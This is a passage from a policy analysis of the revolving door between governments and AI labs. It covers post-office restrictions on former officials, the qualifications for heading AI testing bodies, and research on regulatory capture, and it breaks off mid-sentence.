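3. He must not advise Anthropic on bids or contracts that relate to the government's work.
4. He must limit his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics, and avoid subjects that conflict with his time as prime minister.
5. He must not initiate any contact with the government on Anthropic's behalf.

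The first condition has no end date. The other four last two years, which the committee counted from his last day in office, so they ran out in July 2026, about nine months after he took the job at Anthropic. A separate ban on paid lobbying continues for as long as he is an MP.

Nobody outside the arrangement seems to have been responsible for checking that Sunak complied. The committee reminded him that propriety was his personal responsibility and told him to report any change in the role. Anthropic confirmed in writing that other staff would deal with the government and that it had set up internal procedures. The letter mentions no inspections or penalties, so compliance depended mainly on Sunak and Anthropic, who might both have gained from a breach. The government has since abolished the committee. The Civil Service Commission now advises at least some former officials, including a former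 government chief digital officer who joined an AI trade body (the Civil Service Commission's *Advisory Board Member, UKAI Trade Organisation Limited* (2026)).

Sunak also took an advisory role at Microsoft, according to Dnews' *Περιστρεφόμενες θύρες*, a Greek news report on the revolving door.

### Liam Booth-Smith

Booth-Smith was Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street and joined Anthropic before Sunak did. He sat in on a May 2023 meeting between the prime minister and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and said he did not speak. He got the Anthropic job by answering an advertisement, which the Cabinet Office counted in his favour.

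Booth-Smith was going to work in external affairs, so ACOBA worried more about lobbying. Its *Advice Letter* (2025) barred him for two years from any engagement with the British government on Anthropic's behalf, although he could respond if the government contacted him. It also barred him from lobbying his contacts in other governments to win business. The Cabinet Office had pointed out that Anthropic might win more government contracts, and that Booth-Smith understood how such contracts worked and knew people who could help.

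His two-year restrictions also began the day he left government in May 2024, so they expired in May 2026. On 4 December The National reported that Anthropic had sent him, as its regional policy leader, to a reception at Buckingham Palace where King Charles launched a set of AI principles. Attending broke no restriction, because his had expired and the host was the King, not a minister. But his job became more public soon after the restrictions ended, and the same could happen with any restriction that has a fixed end date.

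### Osborne, Nakasone and Cuéllar

Osborne ran the British Treasury until 2016, when OpenAI was less than a year old, so he probably had little useful inside information when he joined the company nine years later. His contacts were probably more useful, since Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025) described the job as working with governments on AI infrastructure. Osborne said that OpenAI's leaders "care very deeply" about developing AI responsibly, according to UKTN's *Former chancellor joins OpenAI to oversee international projects* (2025).

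Nakasone, a retired general, joined OpenAI's board only four months after leaving the National Security Agency. His cybersecurity background is relevant to a company whose models can help hackers, and OpenAI listed him as a member of the same safety committee that Christiano later joined. Because he took an oversight role inside the company, it is easier to argue that he was recruited for his expertise than it is for Osborne.

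Cuéllar was a justice of California's Supreme Court and served in three presidential administrations. In January 2026 he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that selects members of the company's board and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, according to Anthropic (2026). He planned to return to Stanford that summer, but in August he left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He is in charge of the company's relationships with governments, and Clifford reports to him.

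Cuéllar had also co-led a 2025 study that informed SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to report on their safety standards and on incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). That doesn't show that Cuéllar favoured the company, since the law puts duties on Anthropic and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

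As a member of the trust, he helped to oversee Anthropic from outside for about seven months, then took a job there with no gap. An independent trustee who might later want a post at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. There is no sign that anyone discussed a job with him while he was a trustee, but the trust's rule against financial stakes would not have covered such a discussion.

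### Expertise or access?

The companies say they are hiring people for their judgement. OpenAI's foundation wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and an Anthropic spokesperson told Dastin that Cuéllar was a consensus builder with wide government experience. This reasoning has some merit, since a lab whose managers have never worked in government may misread what officials fear or fail to see why an incident alarms the public. Oren Cass, a conservative policy analyst and a friend of Cuéllar's, expected him to look for the root of any disagreement with the Trump administration.

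Critics think the companies are buying access. Tom Brake, a former MP who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued in remarks quoted by Dnews that anyone who takes government information on AI to a company soon after leaving office gives that company an enormous advantage. Darling wrote that British start-ups would now compete for public contracts against a man with the phone number of every senior politician who matters.

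Judging by their jobs, labs seem to want former officials more for dealing with governments than for safety work. Christiano and Nakasone went into safety oversight, where knowledge of public risk is plainly useful. But Cuéllar, Clifford and Osborne deal with governments, and Booth-Smith's external affairs job has grown into a regional policy role. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, joined OpenAI in June 2026 to work on its policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). This is a small group of well-known people, though, and less prominent hires may do different work.

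No evidence has emerged in any of these cases that an official changed a decision, a contract or a test result for a future employer, and access alone does not show favouritism. In the cases of Sunak and Booth-Smith, the Cabinet Office looked for decisions specific to Anthropic and reported none. No comparable public check seems to exist for Kelly, who had more direct official dealings with her future employer than either of them.

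The public can also lose out when no favour is involved. An expert who joins a lab may keep the same opinions, but outsiders can no longer tell whether he is holding something back. Darling wrote that Ball was surprised when people attributed his online commentary to OpenAI after he joined. Darling told people who make such moves that "we don't have to take you seriously as independent actors anymore". Some of Christiano's critics made much the same point.

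## What qualifications does the job need?

The head of an AI testing body chooses what to test, sets the pass mark, decides what to publish and whom to hire, approves auditors and picks the moment to confront a lab. To do all this well, a head needs:

1. enough technical judgement to challenge a lab's evidence
2. experience of running an institution
3. knowledge of law and rule-making
4. standing with governments and with the labs
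5. access to classified information
6. freedom from the labs' money.

Hardly anyone will meet all six requirements. A chief scientist, a lawyer or a good deputy can make up for some gaps but not all.

### What each requirement involves

A lab that wants to release a model will offer evidence that it is safe, and the head of the body has to notice what that evidence leaves out. There is no settled science of testing frontier models, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026). Models reach the top score on existing benchmarks, results often come without a margin of error, and a certificate can go out of date as soon as the developer changes the system.

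A head who doesn't think to ask how many times a test was run could accept very weak evidence. Suppose a lab reports that it ran a model 100 times and never saw it attempt a cyberattack. If the model attempts one in 1% of runs, and the runs are independent, the lab would see no attempts about 37% of the time. It would need about 300 runs without an attempt to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

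Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave a different example in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Testers who check only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. The head has to understand why that test isn't good enough, but doesn't have to design a better one.

Running the institution is a job in itself. AISI has about 200 staff in research, engineering, policy, operations and national security, many of whom could work for the companies they test. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI came to the commission in 2024 because it wanted to hire some of the most heavily recruited people in their fields. CAISI also has trouble hiring, and NIST advertised a post there under a special hiring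 authority for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". A head who has never dealt with public-sector hiring could lose months learning how it works.

The head also has to protect what the labs hand over. A body with early access to every lab's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article.

How much legal knowledge a leader needs depends on the body. CAISI doesn't make binding rules, so its director can probably manage with ordinary legal advice. SAFA would need a fair procedure for approving auditors and a defensible reason for rejecting one, and its members would have to cooperate without breaking antitrust law. The head of a regulator needs far more legal knowledge. Under *49 U.S.C. § 106* (OpenJurist), the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must act on a petition for a new rule within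 six months and finish a regulation within 16 months of the end of public comments. Twice a year, the FAA must send Congress a list of the deadlines it missed.

The head's standing matters most where the body has little power. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, labs currently give testers access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement, so the head must be someone the labs will work with. But labs may prefer someone who never causes them trouble, so industry approval is weak evidence that a candidate is suitable. The head also needs the government's attention, which Chris Fall apparently struggled to get when the White House left CAISI out of its Gold Eagle initiative. If the body's standards are meant to be adopted abroad, officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will also have to take the head seriously.

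Access to classified information has no real equivalent in the FINRA model. The same article notes that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, while tests of frontier models soon would. A head without clearance might not be allowed to know why a cleared deputy wanted to stop a release. Not all staff need clearance, though. AISI requires vetting for only some jobs and can hire people of almost any nationality for technical ones. A candidate can apply for clearance after being chosen, so lacking it shouldn't rule anyone out.

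Being financially independent of the AI labs involves more than owning no shares in them. The FAA's leaders may not hold a financial interest in an aviation company, and the ban covers stock options, debts and paid employment, though it exempts index funds. Disclosure lets an agency see a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. NIST required the evaluator it was hiring for CAISI to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards.

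SAFA has a harder problem because the labs would probably pay its head's salary, so even a head with no investments would depend on them for income. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want neutral funders to pay for writing the safety specifications and industry to pay for shared testing equipment.

### What a deputy can supply

The British government splits the job of leading AISI between two people. When AISI advertised for a director in 2026, it described the director and the chief research officer as "equal co-leaders". The chief research officer leads scientific direction and technical capability, while the director handles policy, national security and operations. They share responsibility for strategy, delivery and reputation. So the government does not seem to expect the director to be the institute's best scientist.

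A director can rely on an excellent chief research officer while the two agree, but needs some technical judgement for when they disagree. Suppose the research officer finds a test result alarming and the director thinks it is too weak to justify a quarrel with a lab. A director who can't follow the technical argument has to either defer to the research officer or overrule them without really knowing why.

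Much of the deeper expertise is in jobs below the director. AISI looks for people who have led advanced research or technical programmes to run its workstreams. For the higher grade of a CAISI job evaluating biological AI models, NIST wanted a recognised technical authority, such as the author of a widely used benchmark. For another post, it wanted an "authoritative technical voice" on AI standards. There seems to be no similar public notice for the CAISI director's job, so it is hard to know what the Commerce Department was looking for when it chose Collin Burns and then Fall.

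A general counsel can supply most of the legal knowledge. Management is also fairly easy to share with a deputy. AISI advertised such a post in *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, with a salary of up to £117,800.

The head needs their own security clearance, because a deputy's doesn't extend to them. A deputy's standing can help only a little, since a minister or a lab's chief executive will usually want to deal with the person in charge. The head also needs to be financially independent. A deputy could take over a decision about a company in which the head owns shares, but there are so few frontier labs that the head would miss a large part of the work. Paul Christiano's recusal from all model evaluations at CAISI shows how quickly recusals can expand, even for an adviser.

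CAISI's director probably has to meet more of the requirements personally than AISI's does, because CAISI's budget is far smaller and can pay for fewer senior deputies.

### Five backgrounds compared

The entries in this table are judgements about typical careers, not measurements, and individuals can differ a lot from them.

| Background | Technical judgement | Running an institution | Law and rule-making | Standing | Classified access | Freedom from labs' money |
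|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political official | Usually weak | Varies widely | Often fair | Strong with allies; may fade after an election | Often had it in office | Usually good, unless investments or job hopes get in the way |
| Career civil servant | Depends on the agency | Strong | Good | Strong inside government, weaker with labs | Often has it | Usually good |
| Regulator | Strong, but in another industry | Strong | Strongest | Good with officials; labs may be wary | Varies | Usually good; earlier clients may matter |
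| AI researcher from a lab | Strongest | Often limited to research teams | Usually weak | Strong with some labs; governments may be suspicious | Usually needs new vetting | Weakest, because of shares and old colleagues |
| Academic or independent evaluator | Strong | Often limited to small groups | Usually weak | Good with researchers | Usually needs new vetting | Fair; grants, contracts and access can create dependence |

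"Former official" is therefore too broad a category to be very useful. Jay Clayton (financial regulation), Fall (science administration) and Sriram Krishnan (venture capital) have all worked in government, but they would need quite different deputies.

A former regulator would suit a body that can write rules and penalize firms. Someone like Clayton would understand how to write rules that firms can't easily evade, and what evidence a penalty requires. But financial regulators have accounts and trading records to inspect, while AI testers are still working out what to measure, so a former regulator would rely heavily on a chief scientist. At a small testing office like CAISI, many of a regulator's legal skills would be of little use.

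The independent evaluator looks like the best compromise for a testing institute, provided someone else can run the operations. But as the Associated Press pointed out, the labs can restrict outside evaluators' access or stop using them. An evaluator who has spent years keeping several labs willing to cooperate may have learned to be careful about offending them. A civil servant with scientific training might be a safer choice, but would probably take longer to win the respect of the labs' researchers.

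The lab researcher is the hardest case. Burns had the technical background that the others might lack, but according to accounts of his removal, the main reason was his ties to Anthropic. As chief scientist, a lab researcher would apply the same knowledge, and someone without those ties would make the final decision.

### Does background predict performance?

Political scientists have studied a similar question elsewhere in government. Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, compared US federal programmes run by political appointees with those run by career managers. The title refers to the Pendleton Act of 1883, which created a merit-based civil service.

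Lewis used scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, the George W. Bush administration's system for grading programmes from 0 to 100. Agency staff and examiners from the president's budget office answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each programme. Half the score depended on the programme's results, and the rest on its purpose and design, planning and management. He collected scores for 614 programmes and the appointment status of 242 of the 245 bureau chiefs who ran them.

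The chiefs fell mainly into three groups: presidential appointees confirmed by the Senate, political appointees in the Senior Executive Service (a corps of top managers), and career staff in that same service.

| | Career managers | Appointed senior executives | Senate-confirmed appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had worked in the bureau before | 71% | 37% | 25% |
| Had managed in the private sector | 4% | 52% | 46% |
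| Average time as chief | 38 months | 17 months | 20 months |
| Average score | 69.6 | 58.7 | 63.5 |

The raw gap could be misleading, because appointees ran bigger programmes that may be harder to manage. Lewis adjusted for the programme's budget and type, features of the bureau, and the president's party when the programme began. Programmes under appointees still scored 5 to 6 points lower. The difference is modest, roughly enough to move a programme from the 5th percentile to the 10th.

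He then looked at which parts of a manager's career might explain it. Chiefs who had already worked in the bureau scored 4 to 5 points higher. An extra ten months in the job added another 2 to 2.5 points, although the benefit shrank over time and disappeared after seven to ten years. A master's degree or doctorate, business experience, and work in another federal department didn't seem to help.

Lewis found no evidence that general experience of public management improved a programme's overall score, though knowledge of the particular bureau did seem to help. This counts against the idea that a distinguished government career prepares someone to lead any agency.

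Chiefs who had worked in Congress or the White House scored about 13 to 14 points higher on the section about purpose and design, but not on planning, management or results. They seem to have been better at turning political wishes into a clear mission. A new AI body could use that skill. SAFA's role in testing is still unsettled, and Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn told the Associated Press that government evaluators have an "unclear mission" when labs are also hiring outside firms. A former White House official might therefore be most useful in the first year, when somebody has to decide what the body is for.

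There are several reasons to be cautious about the study. Managers were not assigned to programmes at random, so appointees may simply have got the hardest jobs. Lewis ran a statistical check for this and found no reason to abandon his main estimates, but such a check can't exclude every hidden difference. When he used the budget office's overall verdicts, such as "adequate" or "effective", instead of the numerical scores, the gap between appointees and career managers was no longer clear. The effects of bureau experience and tenure also became smaller and less certain when he compared managers within the same department.

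The scores may have been politically biased. A Republican administration graded the programmes, and those begun under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower. Lewis argued that any favouritism would probably have helped the administration's own appointees, so the true gap would be larger. That seems plausible, but it doesn't make the scores neutral.

A later study, *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis, 2012), used a larger sample of 1,016 programmes and separated appointees by how they had got their jobs. Programmes run by people from the president's campaign or party scored lower than those run by other appointees or career professionals. This suggests that a founder should worry less about whether a candidate once held a political post than about whether the candidate got it for scientific knowledge or as a reward for campaign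 work.

Neither study provides much evidence about independence. The scores measured how well a programme was designed and managed, and an AI overseer could score well while being lenient with the labs. The studies also covered established federal programmes, so they provide little evidence about a private body like SAFA. Nobody can have ten years' experience inside an institution that is three years old or doesn't exist yet. The closest substitute is experience at AISI or CAISI, but the labs also want to hire people who have it.

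The result on tenure seems easier to apply. Senate-confirmed chiefs in Lewis's sample had served 20 months on average, and he considered even that a disadvantage. Fall left CAISI far sooner.

### How laws define the qualifications

Lewis opened his study with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) because newspapers and officials had asked whether its many political appointees contributed to its poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Security Debrief noted that requirements for the agency's head followed the storm. Under *6 USC 313* (OpenJurist), the president must choose an administrator with "a demonstrated ability in and knowledge of emergency management and homeland security" and at least five years of executive leadership and management experience in the public or private sector.

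The word "demonstrated" is useful because it refers to a record that senators can examine before they vote. The law still sets only a minimum. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Federal Position Descriptions* adds experience running large federal programmes, which would exclude some business executives whom the statute allows.

Under the U.S. Code (2011), the FAA administrator had to be a civilian with "experience in a field directly related to aviation". Congress has since added a requirement for experience in organisational management, apparently because it decided that knowing about aviation wasn't enough to run the agency. In the current version, the same test applies to the deputy.

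The FAA administrator serves a five-year term and can't have retired from the armed forces within the seven years before nomination. The qualifications clause sets no similar waiting period for someone who has just left an airline or an aircraft manufacturer, and the ban on financial interests applies once the person is in office. Congress therefore limited recent military careers more strictly than recent industry ones.

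The U.S. Code's *General organization* sets different requirements for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate. At least three of its five members must be appointed for their "technical qualification, professional standing, and demonstrated knowledge" in fields the law lists, including accident reconstruction, safety engineering, human factors and transport regulation. No more than three members may come from one party. Members serve for five years, and the statute allows the president to remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct.

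The chair doesn't have to be one of the three technical members. So Congress required expertise on the board as a whole but allowed a chair with other strengths, much as AISI does with its two leaders.

A former NTSB member said in Aviation Week that appointees have either excellent transport credentials or excellent political connections, and that the former member first asks anyone who wants a seat which party they belong to. The board had also been short of members for nearly five years. A strict clause can keep out unqualified candidates, but it can't make a president nominate a good one quickly.

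The fixed terms may matter as much as the experience rules. In Lewis's study, programmes whose chiefs served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others, about twice the gap between career managers and appointees. But only 7% of the programmes had such chiefs, and their bureaus may have been unusual in other ways, so this is weak evidence that fixed terms improve performance.

It is unclear whether any law sets qualifications for the head of CAISI. If one exists, it had no visible effect on the 2026 appointments, and public accounts of them don't seem to mention it.

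The FAA's wording would be hard to copy for AI because most people who have built frontier models did so at a handful of labs, whereas people can learn about aviation at airlines, airports, manufacturers and universities, or in the armed forces. A rule that required direct experience of frontier AI would favour candidates with the strongest ties to those labs, but a looser rule about experience "related to AI" would let in an investor who had funded a few start-ups.

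Listing the relevant skills in law, as the NTSB's statute does, would avoid some of this. The list could include model evaluation, cybersecurity, biosecurity or safety engineering, which people can learn outside the labs. Reserving seats for technical members would also mean the chair doesn't need expertise in every field, but that requires a board, and CAISI has only a director.

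## How could a past or future employer affect an overseer's decisions?

Someone who knows frontier AI well enough to oversee it has often worked for a lab and may want to work for one later. Hoping for a job at Google gives the head of an oversight body a reason to please Google in particular. Past work at a lab could have a broader effect, because a head who came to see AI the way most lab researchers do may go easy on every lab without wanting anything from any of them. Critics often call both problems "the revolving door", which makes it hard to know which decisions to distrust.

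### Hope of a later job

The simplest worry is that an official goes easy on a company that might hire her. Brezis and Weiss (1997) treat a later job as an implicit bribe when it pays more than the official could earn elsewhere. Sometimes the bargain is explicit enough to prosecute. *Leave the Door Open?* (Eckstein, Granov and Shillo, 2026) recounts the case of Darleen Druyun, an Air Force official who approved a Boeing contract at inflated prices to improve her chances of a lucrative job there. She was sentenced to nine months in prison.

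Such plain cases are probably rare, because nobody has to state the bargain. De Chiara and Schwarz (2021), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, model how it could work without an agreement. A firm wants approval for a product that would earn it *G*. The product has probability *q* of being unsafe, in which case it would do damage *D*. They assume that *D* > *G* > *qD*, so an unsafe product does more harm than good, but a policymaker with no further information should still approve the product. An expert looks for evidence of danger. He can't invent evidence, but he can help the firm by hiding what he finds.

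The firm gets its approval first and could then refuse to hire the expert. If they deal with each other only once, he has no reason to trust it. But a patient firm that expects to face many more experts can hire the lenient one publicly, so the next expert will see that it rewards leniency. The firm couldn't show this with a bribe, which has to stay secret. It can also defend the hire in court as the recruitment of a skilled person.

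This fits frontier AI fairly well, since the same few labs keep bringing new models to the same few testing bodies. An official who sees a predecessor take a well-paid job at a lab might conclude that leniency leads to such jobs, even if the lab didn't intend the job as a reward.

If officials are lenient because they hope for a job at a lab, we would expect them to favour labs that are hiring and to become more lenient as they get closer to leaving. We would expect little of this leniency from officials who are about to retire.

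### Shares and loyalties from an earlier job

An official who still owns shares in a lab gains when its model comes out on time, even if she never goes back to work there. She may also gain when a rival's model is late. Her shares are therefore likely to make her lenient towards that lab and strict with its competitors. This incentive should end when she sells them.

Loyalty to a former employer is hard to get rid of. An overseer who used to work at a lab may trust her old colleagues' test results and check other labs' results more carefully. One who left after a quarrel might instead treat the lab unfairly, so an overseer's decisions about a former employer deserve scrutiny whether she left on good or bad terms.

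### Shared outlook

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), Kwak, a law professor, describes "cultural capture", a kind of influence that can affect regulators who have no shares in a company and no job offer from it. He argues that regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status or people they know socially.

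Much of his evidence comes from laboratory experiments. In one, people gave more money to members of their own group and were less likely to punish them, even though the groups had little meaning. In another, researchers assigned some players a "star" status effectively at random, and those players received better offers in a bargaining game. Unlike these players, a regulator has lawyers and a statute to follow, so the experiments show that the tendency exists but not how strong it is in office.

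In one anecdote from banking, staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution in 2010. An executive there introduced himself to a man he took for a member of the agency's team. The man replied, "No, I'm one of you," and said he worked for a bank regulator.

In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) "completely" concedes that the theory is hard to prove, since regulatory decisions always have several possible causes. In the 1990s, for example, the main regulator of national banks proposed a rule that helped Citibank defeat a lawsuit over late fees. That looks like capture, but someone could sincerely believe that freeing banks from 50 sets of state rules would make credit cheaper.

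Kwak expects culture to matter more when an issue is complex and the agency has little capacity to study it, and both seem true of CAISI. But a shared outlook doesn't have to favour the firms. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, where people tend to arrive with strong views about protecting the environment. Similarly, people may join an AI testing institute because AI worries them, which could make them harder for the firms to win over. But many lab employees have the same worries, so a tester may still identify with them.

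If cultural capture is occurring, officials who stay in government should be as lenient as those who leave, and the whole industry should benefit.

### Information and money

An overseer can depend on the labs even if its head has no tie to any of them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulators often know much less than the firms they regulate and find it hard not to defer to them, even when no one is corrupt. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), fast innovation and concentrated resources make this worse, and AI is a prime example of both. A firm can also supply too much information. Kwak cites "information capture", in which interest groups flood an agency with complex submissions that it must legally consider.

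Funding from supervised firms can have a similar effect. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former US banking regulator, collected fees from the firms it supervised. Kwak considers it perhaps the worst offender before the 2008 financial crisis, because it seemed to attract firms by promising lax regulation. It let the bank IndyMac backdate new capital to look healthier than it was.

This is a problem for *Both eyes open* (2023), which suggests that a market of many private AI regulators would be harder to capture than a public regulator. Whether that is true would depend largely on who chooses the regulator. If labs could pick from a list of approved auditors, each auditor would have the same reason to be lenient that the thrift office had.

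Replacing the head wouldn't solve any of this, because a new head would need the same data from the same labs and might also need the same fees.

### Contacts and inside knowledge

An official can also do harm after leaving, by using inside knowledge to help a new employer. She knows what the overseer's tests miss and whom to call about a delay. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* lists this as a separate concern from leniency in office. A review of her earlier decisions would not reveal it if those decisions were faultless, as they may have been.

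An official who expects to sell her knowledge after leaving office could also write complicated rules so that companies will need her help to follow them, and those rules would make her look strict.

### Why a future job might make an official stricter

Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, argued that the prospect of an industry job can improve regulation. A regulator who studies an industry to make herself employable also becomes better at regulating it. She may then regulate more aggressively, to show firms how skilled she is.

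A simple formula shows where this departs from the usual worry. It is an illustration, not Che's own notation:

*expected career gain = p(s) × (pay at the firm − pay elsewhere)*

Here *s* is how strict the official is, and *p(s)* is her chance of an offer from the firm at that level of strictness. If firms reward leniency, *p* falls as *s* rises, and the pay gap encourages her to be lenient. If firms instead want skill, and strictness is a sign of it, *p* rises with *s*, and the same pay gap encourages her to be strict. So we can't predict from a high lab salary alone whether an official will be lenient or strict.

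Che's argument depends on strictness being good evidence of skill. Anyone can refuse to approve a model, but finding a flaw that the lab's own testers missed is much harder, and a lab might want to hire the person who found it. So the argument is more convincing for technical testing than for a decision to publish an embarrassing report, which takes courage but not much skill. A rival lab or an auditing firm might also value a strict official more than the lab she has just delayed would.

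Eckstein and colleagues cite a 2024 Wall Street Journal headline about Grewal, an SEC official who got tough with Wall Street and then went to work there. This single case shows that his toughness didn't prevent him from getting the job, but it can't show that being tough helped him get it.

Che also argued that tolerating some collusion can help. A regulator who hopes to sell her silence must first find something the firm wants hidden, so she monitors it more closely. Sometimes the deal falls through, and the public benefits from what she found. Tolerating collusion would be reckless for frontier AI, where the hidden finding might concern biological weapons.

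De Chiara and Schwarz note that Che considered a single encounter between regulator and firm. That leaves out the reputation for rewarding lenient officials that a firm can build over many encounters, so his result may be too optimistic for AI. In *Behind the Revolving Door*, Salant (1995) studied repeated dealings and found that regulated utilities could perform better when officials later worked for them, partly because the firms had more reason to invest. This benefit matters less for AI labs, which need little more encouragement to invest.

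### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a director's tests suggest that a new model could help with cyberattacks. The evidence is strong enough that she should delay the release, but nobody would immediately notice if she didn't. She plans to leave her job within a year. All the figures below are invented.

- A job at the lab would pay her $2 million more, over several years, than her next-best job.
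- Her chance of an offer from the lab is 30% if she approves the release and 10% if she delays it.
- If she approves, there is a 15% chance that an incident or a leak exposes what she ignored, which would cost her $1 million in later earnings.
- If she delays, her reputation for rigour brings better offers from other employers, worth $100,000.

Approval raises her chance of the lab job by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.20 × $2 million, or $400,000. It also carries an expected exposure cost of 0.15 × $1 million, or $150,000, and she gives up the $100,000 from her reputation. Approving a model she ought to delay therefore leaves her $150,000 better off.

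| Change to the example | Gain in expected lab pay from approving | Exposure cost and lost reputation | Better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | $250,000 | Approve, by $150,000 |
| Pay gap falls to $1 million | $200,000 | $250,000 | Delay, by $50,000 |
| Chance of exposure rises to 35% | $400,000 | $450,000 | Delay, by $50,000 |
| Reputation for rigour is worth $300,000 | $400,000 | $450,000 | Delay, by $50,000 |
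| Chance of an offer after a delay rises to 35% | −$100,000 | $250,000 | Delay, by $350,000 |

If the other numbers stay the same, her choice reverses once the pay gap falls below $1.25 million, the chance of exposure rises above 30%, or the reputation is worth more than $250,000.

The bottom row shows Che's case. The lab now slightly prefers a director who finds problems, so her career interests and the public interest favor the same decision. If the pay gap doubled to $4 million, her advantage from delaying would rise to $450,000. In the original example, the same change would raise her advantage from approving to $550,000.

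An overseer who favors a past or future employer may be less likely to be caught in AI than in other fields. Testing methods are still unsettled, so the overseer can usually defend a generous reading of the results, and a model that should have been delayed may cause no visible harm. The temptation to favor the employer should therefore be greatest in close calls, which may be most of the hard decisions an overseer makes.

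The example leaves out her conscience. If $150,000 wouldn't make up for how much approving the model would trouble her, she delays it anyway. Few people calculate like this, and Kwak thinks most regulators don't see themselves as trading influence for money. A more likely danger is that she interprets uncertain evidence in the way that suits her career, and sharing the lab's outlook gives her respectable reasons to do so.

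### Four routes into and out of an overseer

A government official who expects the AI labs to create a well-paid post at an oversight body they fund has a reason to treat them gently while she is still in office. Once she has the post, she depends on them for her salary and her budget. ETV Bharat reported that the labs had approached both Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar about running SAFA, but there is no sign that either had such a post in mind while in office.

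A researcher who moves from a lab to an overseer has the advantage of depending least on the labs' explanations. But she may still own shares in the lab, have friends there and think about risk as the lab does. *Both eyes open* warns that this kind of recruitment can produce "group-think about what the risks are". She may also want to go back, so the hope of a later job could influence her too.

When someone moves from an oversight body to a lab, the hope of being hired matters before the move, and her contacts and inside knowledge matter after it. Che's argument also fits this route best. She could get the same job after being lenient or strict, so the move alone doesn't show which incentive influenced her.

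No one seems yet to have moved from government to an AI lab and then become head of an AI testing body. Such a person could have shares in the lab, friends in both places and reason to expect another move. She might also be the best-qualified candidate, because she would know how ministers make decisions and how labs test their models. Her independence would be very hard to judge, since each job would naturally qualify her for the next.

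### What is unusual about AI

Frontier AI has few employers, so a tester who offends Google loses a large part of the job market, while a bank examiner who offends one bank can apply to many others. There are also fewer rivals to reward the tester for being strict, which weakens Che's argument. Still, the labs compete for the same small group of people, and one lab might be glad to hire someone who had embarrassed another.

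Labs also pay partly in shares, and very large awards can make the pay gap much wider than salaries alone suggest. The value of those shares depends on the lab's success, which the official's decision can affect. If she approves a valuable model and later joins the lab, she may share in the profits from it. *Both eyes open* suggests, without modeling it, that the reward for being first to market could be large enough for companies to outbid any incentive a government offers its regulators.

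Knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. An official who wants to sell what she knows about a lab's unreleased model or a testing method has to leave soon, though her contacts keep their value for longer. Oversight bodies want people whose knowledge is current, but those people have often just left a lab, so their ties to it are fresh.

### Loyalty to a government

A former official may also be loyal to the party or president that appointed her. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) describes an inverse of regulatory capture, in which the regulator is the threat, and notes that proposals for governing AI rarely deal with it. A head who owes her career to a president could delay a model from a lab he dislikes or approve one from a company he favours. A check for industry ties would miss this loyalty if she owned no shares and had no wish to work for a lab.

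If this were happening, a lab's treatment would depend on its political standing and might change after an election, even with no new evidence about its models. The Trump administration's relations with Anthropic are a reason to take this possibility seriously. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, reportedly dropped Collin Burns over his ties to the company and later restricted its models. Security concerns may have justified the restrictions, but outsiders can't easily check.

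Political loyalty can also give companies influence over an agency. Kwak notes that firms can support legislators, who then put pressure on an agency. A lab could work through a president in a similar way. If the agency's head already did what the president wanted, a lab that had his support wouldn't need to offer her a job.

Having no government supervisor would give SAFA some protection. But if the labs chose a chief executive for her White House contacts, she would have a reason to keep those contacts happy.

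## What have studies of other industries found about people who change sides?

Officials who later joined the industry they oversaw were more lenient than their colleagues in some fields and stricter in others. US patent examiners and state insurance commissioners who changed sides had been more lenient. SEC lawyers who left for private law firms had, if anything, been tougher. Credit analysts at Moody's, a private rating agency, became more accurate when they had a better chance of a job at a bank, but rating a particular bank generously also raised their chance of being hired by it.

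Researchers usually compare the decisions made in office by people who later changed sides, whom they call "revolvers", with those of colleagues who stayed. The comparison can mislead because a revolver may have had easier cases, or may have admired a firm for good reasons and then gone to work there. The studies differ a lot in how well they account for these possibilities.

### Where revolvers were lenient

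The most detailed evidence comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners have a lot of freedom because their supervisors are busy and mostly approve their decisions. They also have a reason to look for other work, since an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while a new patent attorney can start on as much as $160,000.

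Put simply, the researchers estimated this equation:

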